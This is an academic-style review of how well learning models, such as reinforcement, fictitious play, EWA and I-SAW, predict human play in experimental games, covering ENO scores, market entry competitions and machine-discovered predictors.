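When Balietti and colleagues ran five of the designs with real players, the equilibrium model explained the data best overall, but not in every design. They then added a simple reinforcement model based on Erev and Roth's, and it did better than all three original models. This is encouraging for reinforcement because the criterion for choosing the designs gave it no special advantage. But each person played only three rounds, which left very little room for learning. The designs also separated the three original models but may not separate reinforcement from them, so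 the natural next step is to repeat the search with reinforcement among the candidates.

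## How well the models predict games they were not fitted to

Balietti and colleagues looked for games that would distinguish between their models. A forecaster needs to know how accurate a model is in a game it was not fitted to. When each player has two actions, average play in a game consists of two numbers, one for each player. Chmura and colleagues point out that fitting even one parameter separately to each game therefore gives a model half as many fitted parameters as numbers to match. The best step size for Sarin and Vahid's model varied enormously between games, but a forecaster has to choose one value in advance.

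Other researchers had picked most of Erev and Roth's twelve games for their own purposes, so a model that predicts play in each game well when fitted to the other eleven may still do much better or worse in a new game.

### Forty games drawn at random

Erev and colleagues solved this problem by choosing the games at random. For each game, they drew four probabilities of winning, each uniformly from 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and kept the game if its only equilibrium was mixed. One pair played each of the first 30 games, and nine pairs played each of the other ten, with three pairs per game in each of Boston, Haifa and Pittsburgh. They fitted the models to the first 30 games and then used them, unchanged, to predict the other ten.

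They judged each prediction against an obvious alternative, which is to watch some other people play the game and assume that the next player will do what they did on average. Let $S^2$ be the variance among people who play the same role in the same game. The average of $m$ earlier players misses a new player by $S^2$, because people differ, plus $S^2/m$, because an average of a few people is itself uncertain. If the model's MSD from individual players is $M$, the two forecasts are equally good when $S^2 + S^2/m = M$, or

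$$m = \frac{S^2}{M - S^2}.$$

Erev and colleagues call this value of $m$ the model's equivalent number of observations (ENO). The table gives the ENO for the ten new games and the MSDs over all 500 rounds, with the MSDs multiplied by 100. Their "reinforcement learning" model is payoff assessment with logit choice, and the normalised models adjust the precision for how much payoffs vary. Impulse balance equilibrium, proposed by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, is a fixed prediction in which missed payoffs pull players equally towards each action.

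| Model | MSD, 30 fitted games | MSD, 10 new games | ENO, all rounds | ENO, first 100 | ENO, last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff assessment, normalised | 2.15 | 2.73 | 14.0 | 37.8 | 25.2 |
| Payoff assessment | 2.23 | 2.74 | 13.6 | 37.4 | 12.7 |
| Fictitious play, normalised | 2.70 | 2.74 | 13.6 | 7.1 | 107.1 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 2.39 | 2.87 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| EWA | 2.11 | 2.84 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 15.4 |
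| Impulse balance equilibrium | 3.33 | 2.93 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 31.1 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.89 | 5.72 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Over all 500 rounds, the play of one observed pair predicts the next pair's play better than the Nash equilibrium does, while the payoff assessment model predicts it as well as the average of nearly 14 observed pairs. When that model's prediction is combined with the average of nine observed pairs, the model should still get about 60% of the weight. EWA, with five parameters, fitted the 30 games best but predicted the new ones less well than three of the two-parameter models.

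Much of each MSD comes from variation among people in the same position. $S^2$, which measures this variation, was 0.0255 over all rounds, so people typically differed from their group's average by 16 percentage points. After subtracting $S^2$ from each MSD, payoff assessment's predictions miss the group average by about 4 points and equilibrium's by about 18.

The ENO exaggerates differences between good models because it divides by a number close to zero. In the last 100 rounds, normalised fictitious play has an ENO of 107 and normalised payoff assessment has an ENO of 25, but their MSDs are 0.0387 and 0.0399. With nine pairs per game, chance could easily produce a gap that small between the MSDs. The ENO also depends on how much the players differ from one another. If they had differed half as much, payoff assessment would have had an ENO between three and four, with the same error in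 predicting the average.

Normalised fictitious play was still worth 9.9 observations when its parameters came from an earlier study of people making choices without an opponent, which is perhaps the most impressive result. These results are strong evidence that simple learning models can forecast average play in two-action constant-sum games with known payoffs, but they don't show which learning model is right.

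### Twelve games, judged two ways

Chmura and colleagues compared learning models on six constant-sum games and six other games, all with two actions per player and no equilibrium except a mixed one. The data came from an earlier experiment by Selten and Chmura, in which 864 people played for 200 rounds in groups of eight, with opponents drawn at random each round.

Two of the models were new. In one of them, impulse matching, a player compares what each of her actions would have earned against her opponent's choice. She adds the difference to the score of the better action, whether or not she chose it, and chooses by the ratio rule. Payoffs above the amount she could guarantee herself count for half, so losses weigh twice as much as gains. In the small game between Row and Column, Row can guarantee only 0, so there are no losses. After the usual four rounds, Up has been better once, by 1,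 and Down three times, by 0.5 each time, so Row plays Up with probability 0.4. If both players learned this way, Row would end up playing Up about 59% of the time and Column would play Left about 41%, compared with 50% and 33% in the Nash equilibrium.

The other new model, action sampling, is a variant of fictitious play in which the player draws a few of her opponents' past actions at random and chooses the best reply to them. Chmura and colleagues compared both new models with self-tuning EWA and a running-total model with no parameters.

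When simulated players played whole games against each other, impulse matching and action sampling typically came within about 5 percentage points of how often people chose each action on average. Self-tuning EWA was off by about 20 points because it predicted that players would choose their actions almost equally often in every game. In one game, people in the row role chose Up 8% of the time, while its simulated players chose it 50% of the time. Chmura and colleagues suspect that simulated players went wrong because they reacted to inaccurate histories produced by other simulated players.

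The running total scored about as badly as self-tuning EWA, but partly for a different reason. Its average choice shares were considerably closer to the real ones. But Chmura and colleagues compared each simulated group separately with the real average, so a model also scores worse if its groups diverge by chance. This running total starts from zero, so the first few payoffs have an enormous influence. Real groups also vary, but a model doesn't score better for reproducing that variation.

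The ranking changed when the models predicted each person's next choice from that person's real history. Self-tuning EWA came first, followed by impulse matching. A model scores $1 - 2(1-p)^2$ points when it assigned probability $p$ to the chosen action, so a 50/50 prediction scores 0.5. Self-tuning EWA averaged 0.637. Only these two models beat a benchmark that always gives each action a probability equal to its overall share in the experiment. That benchmark scores about 0.60, calculated from the published shares.

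Habit could account for much of this success. People repeated their last choice 74% of the time. A rule that assigns a 100% chance to repeating scores only 0.48, because it loses a full point on every switch. But a rule that assigns a 74% chance would score about 0.615, which also beats the benchmark without any learning from payoffs. Self-tuning EWA can capture such habits because it gives extra credit to the action a player has just chosen.

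The twelve games were not strictly new to any of the models. Chmura and colleagues tuned self-tuning EWA and action sampling on them, and built both new models from equilibrium concepts that had already done well on the same data. The random games offer more independent support, since impulse balance equilibrium predicted their last 100 rounds as well as 31 observations would.

### Market entry and small samples

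In *A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games*, Erev, Ert and Roth (2010) set up a stricter test by inviting other researchers to predict games whose results nobody had seen. In each game, four players decided for 50 rounds whether to enter a market. If $E$ players entered, each entrant earned $10 - kE + G$, where $k$ was a whole number from 2 to 7 and $G$ was a gamble worth roughly zero on average. Those who stayed out were equally likely to win or lose a fraction of $G$. Unlike players in the random constant-sum games, these players didn't know the payoff rule. After each round, they saw what they had earned and what the other choice would have paid.

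Two of the games show why a running score predicts poorly here. In both, $k$ was 5, and in equilibrium players enter between a quarter and a third of the time. In one, $G$ was +90 with a 7% chance and −7 otherwise. In the other, it was +5 with a 93% chance and −70 otherwise. Over the last 25 rounds, people entered 24% of the time in the first game and 57% in the second. They behaved as though the rare big win or loss hardly mattered.

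A possible explanation is that people recall a few past rounds instead of keeping a running score, as in the small sample models that beat self-tuning EWA in Noussair and Qiao's route-choice experiment. Ido Erev and Ernan Haruvy discuss this idea in a handbook chapter on learning and small decisions. Someone who recalls three rounds of the second game has an 80% chance of not recalling a loss of 70, so entering usually looks attractive. More experience doesn't help, because after a thousand rounds she still recalls only three. A running average with a small step size would eventually give the loss its proper weight.

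A running score with a large step size also neglects rare events, but it does so because only the last few rounds have much effect on it. The influence of a round on a running score fades steadily, whereas a player who recalls rounds at random is as likely to think of an old one as a recent one. Erev, Ert and Roth found that people chose the option that had done best in the previous round 67.4% of the time. The figure was 65.4% for the option that had done best two rounds earlier, 65.1% for three rounds and 65.9% for twelve. This fits random recall with some extra weight on the latest round. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because if one option is usually better, people who favour it will often choose the option that did best in an old round whether or not they remember that round.

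The organisers built a model called I-SAW (inertia, sampling and weighting) around this idea. In each round, a player does one of three things. Occasionally she explores, entering with a fixed probability. Sometimes she repeats her last choice, which is more likely when recent payoffs have not surprised her. Otherwise she recalls one, two or three past rounds, averages what each option paid in them, mixes this with the option's average over all rounds, and picks the option with the higher result. I-SAW is therefore partly a running-average model, and players differ in how much weight they give the overall average.

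The competition scored models on their predictions of how often players entered, how much they earned and how often they switched in each half of the game. The table shows how well the organisers' own models fitted the first 40 games. A score of about 1 means the model's errors were no larger than expected from chance variation in the data. A correction published two months later slightly changed some of the results.

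| Model | Overall score | Entry rates, last 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Nash equilibrium | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| Payoff assessment | 11.1 | 16.6 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| EWA | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Payoff assessment, normalised | 5.2 | 10.3 |
| Fictitious play, normalised | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Sampling without inertia | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| I-SAW | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Payoff assessment was among the best models in the random constant-sum games, but here it was the worst of the learning models. Erev and colleagues had noted in the earlier study that learning models differ much more when feedback is limited or when rare outcomes matter. Payoff assessment also leaves out forgone payoffs, which these players saw and responded to.

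*Bounded Memory, Inertia, Sampling and Weighting Model for Market Entry Games* (2011) describes the winning entry, a slightly modified version of I-SAW in which players draw their small sample from only six past rounds instead of the whole game. When the winners estimated this model from the first set of games, it predicted the second set better than I-SAW did, and better than every other entry. This advantage also held when they estimated the model from the second set and predicted the first.

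The runners-up also relied on stored experiences. In *A Loser Can Be a Winner*, Gonzalez, Dutt and Lejarraga (2011) compare two versions of an "instance-based" model they entered, and draw a lesson about how simplicity relates to generalization.

The competition is good evidence that models of this kind can predict new market entry games, but weaker evidence that other kinds could not. The organisers had encouraged entrants to build on the best of the published models, and many had an obvious reason to start from I-SAW. The three models in *Market Entry Prediction Competition 2010*, for example, all extend it. I-SAW also combines small samples with inertia, exploration and differences between people, so we can't tell from its success how much small samples contribute. The table helps a little, since sampling without inertia already beat the running scores.

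### People against the algorithms

Even a model that predicts average play well may respond to an opponent quite differently from a person. Shachat and Swarthout (2002), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, tested this by having people play against the models. They first fitted two models, EWA and Erev and Roth's running total, to games between people. In new sessions, two people played each other for 23 rounds, then the experimenters secretly replaced each person's opponent with an algorithm. The algorithms had been updating their scores since the first round.

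One game was zero-sum, and in equilibrium both players choose Left two thirds of the time. In the other, each player could take a safe payoff of 1 or gamble on getting 2 or 0, and in equilibrium each gambles half the time. When people strayed from equilibrium, the algorithms usually moved towards the best reply, roughly in proportion to how far the person had strayed. This happened in four of the six combinations of game, role and algorithm. Pairs of people showed no such relationship.

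The algorithms detected these openings but responded too weakly to gain from them. One person took the safe payoff in every round, and the running-total algorithm chose the best reply only about 70% of the time. Against human opponents, algorithms and people earned about the same in four of six comparisons, and people earned more in the other two.

In these games, a player gains very little by shifting slightly towards the better action. Suppose player 2 gambles 60% of the time, so player 1 earns 1.2 on average by gambling and 1 by playing safe. Player 1 earns 1.10 if she gambles half the time and 1.12 if she gambles 60% of the time. She has to gamble every time to earn 1.20. An algorithm that always moves a little towards the better action will therefore barely increase its earnings.

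People seem to do the opposite, missing many small opportunities but responding strongly to the ones they notice. In a 1972 experiment that Shachat and Swarthout describe, a computer chose its first action 60% of the time regardless of what people did, and by the end people were giving the best reply about 75% of the time. This fits the volatile beliefs Nyarko and Schotter's players reported. But part of the algorithms' weakness may come from how Shachat and Swarthout fitted them. They estimated one set of parameters for everybody, and for the running total they used average choices over blocks of 20 rounds. Averaging hides sudden changes by individuals, so estimating parameters for each person might have produced sharper responses.

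People can also pass up an opportunity that all of these models predict they would take. In two pairs in the gambling game, player 1 settled on the safe payoff while player 2 gambled almost every time, although player 1 could have doubled her earnings by gambling too. EWA gave these choices a probability so close to zero that Shachat and Swarthout could not fit the model to this game.

### Games in which learning should cycle

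Another way to test learning models is to find games where they predict that play will never settle down. *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009) used two versions of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action called Dumb. The table gives the row player's payoffs. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the "unstable" game and the second is for the "stable" one.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Dumb |
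|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 90 / 60 | 0 | 120 / 150 | 20 |
| **Paper** | 120 / 150 | 90 / 60 | 0 | 20 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 120 / 150 | 90 / 60 | 20 |
| **Dumb** | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium of either game, players choose Dumb half the time and each other action a sixth of the time. When opponents spread their choices evenly over the other three actions, Dumb earns 90 and each of the others averages 70. But Paper does better than Dumb if opponents mostly choose Rock.

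This is why weighted fictitious play makes different predictions for the two games. In the stable game, belief learners should approach the equilibrium. In the unstable game, they should move away from it and end up in a cycle in which most players choose Rock, then most choose Paper, then Scissors. Since one action is always common, Dumb is never worth choosing. Choices vary throughout, but their long-run average is predictable, and it gives Dumb no weight at all. (TASP stands for "time average of the Shapley polygon", the polygon being the cycle.)

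Cason and colleagues had 144 people play one of the games for 80 rounds, in groups of twelve with changing partners. Half of them earned two and a half times as much money per point as the others. Higher pay should make belief learners more precise, so they should choose Dumb less often in the unstable game and more often in the stable one.

| Game | Nash equilibrium | Observed, low pay | Observed, high pay |
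|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 50% | 37% | 26% |
| Stable | 50% | 42% | 38% |

People chose Dumb least often in the unstable game with high pay, as learning theory predicts and equilibrium does not. But they still chose it a quarter of the time, and more often as the session went on. In the stable game, higher pay should have raised the share of Dumb, but the share fell slightly (the difference wasn't statistically significant).

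The theory of the cycle predicted which condition would differ from the others, but the learning process it assumes barely describes what individuals did. The theory assumes that players give forgone payoffs full weight. Cason and colleagues' estimates of EWA put that weight at zero in all four conditions, and at no more than 0.11 when they allowed people to differ in the way Wilcox recommends. The theory also requires a precision above about 0.17, and none of the estimates came near that. In the unstable game with low pay, EWA gave the chosen action a typical probability of 35%, compared with 26% for weighted fictitious play and 25% for random guessing.

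### Predictors found by machine

Comparing the simple models with much more flexible ones can show how much predictable behaviour the simple models miss, but researchers have done this mostly for games that people play only once. The neural network in *ElementaryNet* (2025) can't represent a player who forms beliefs about others and responds to those beliefs. On its own, it predicted people's choices in such games far worse than a network without this restriction, but the gap vanished when the researchers added simulated players who best-respond to the network's predictions. People therefore seem to anticipate others before they have any experience of a game, which is a problem for learning models that assume everyone starts by choosing at random.

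*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of model on 129,087 choices by 411 people who played rock-paper-scissors for 300 rounds against one of 15 computer programs. The first was equilibrium, which gives each action a probability of one third. The second was an extended EWA with a separate set of attractions for every possible history of the last two rounds. The third was a recurrent neural network, which can learn almost any pattern in a sequence. The fourth was a short program written and revised by a language model in a system called AlphaEvolve, which kept the programs that predicted choices well and were easy to read.

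The discovered program predicted choices held out for testing significantly better than the extended EWA did, and about as well as the neural network. EWA therefore missed regularities that a readable program could capture, and the network captured little more than the program did.

The simplest program that predicted people nearly as well as the best one resembles Camerer and Ho's experience-weighted attraction (EWA) model, which also combines reinforcement with beliefs. The program keeps a score for each action, moves it towards recent payoffs, and counts the opponent's past moves to forecast the next one. Unlike ordinary EWA, it keeps separate scores for each combination of moves in the previous round and adds a tendency to repeat the last action. Programs fitted to the play of language models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 kept a more detailed record of the opponent that tracked how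 each move depended on earlier ones.

The extended EWA may have lost partly because it divided experience too finely. Two rounds of rock-paper-scissors have 81 possible histories, so in 300 rounds a player meets each one fewer than four times on average. The discovered program distinguishes only nine situations. The choice of opponents also favours models that take account of recent moves, because many opponents followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time and people could win only by noticing it. Human opponents are less regular, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the simple models miss when people play each other.
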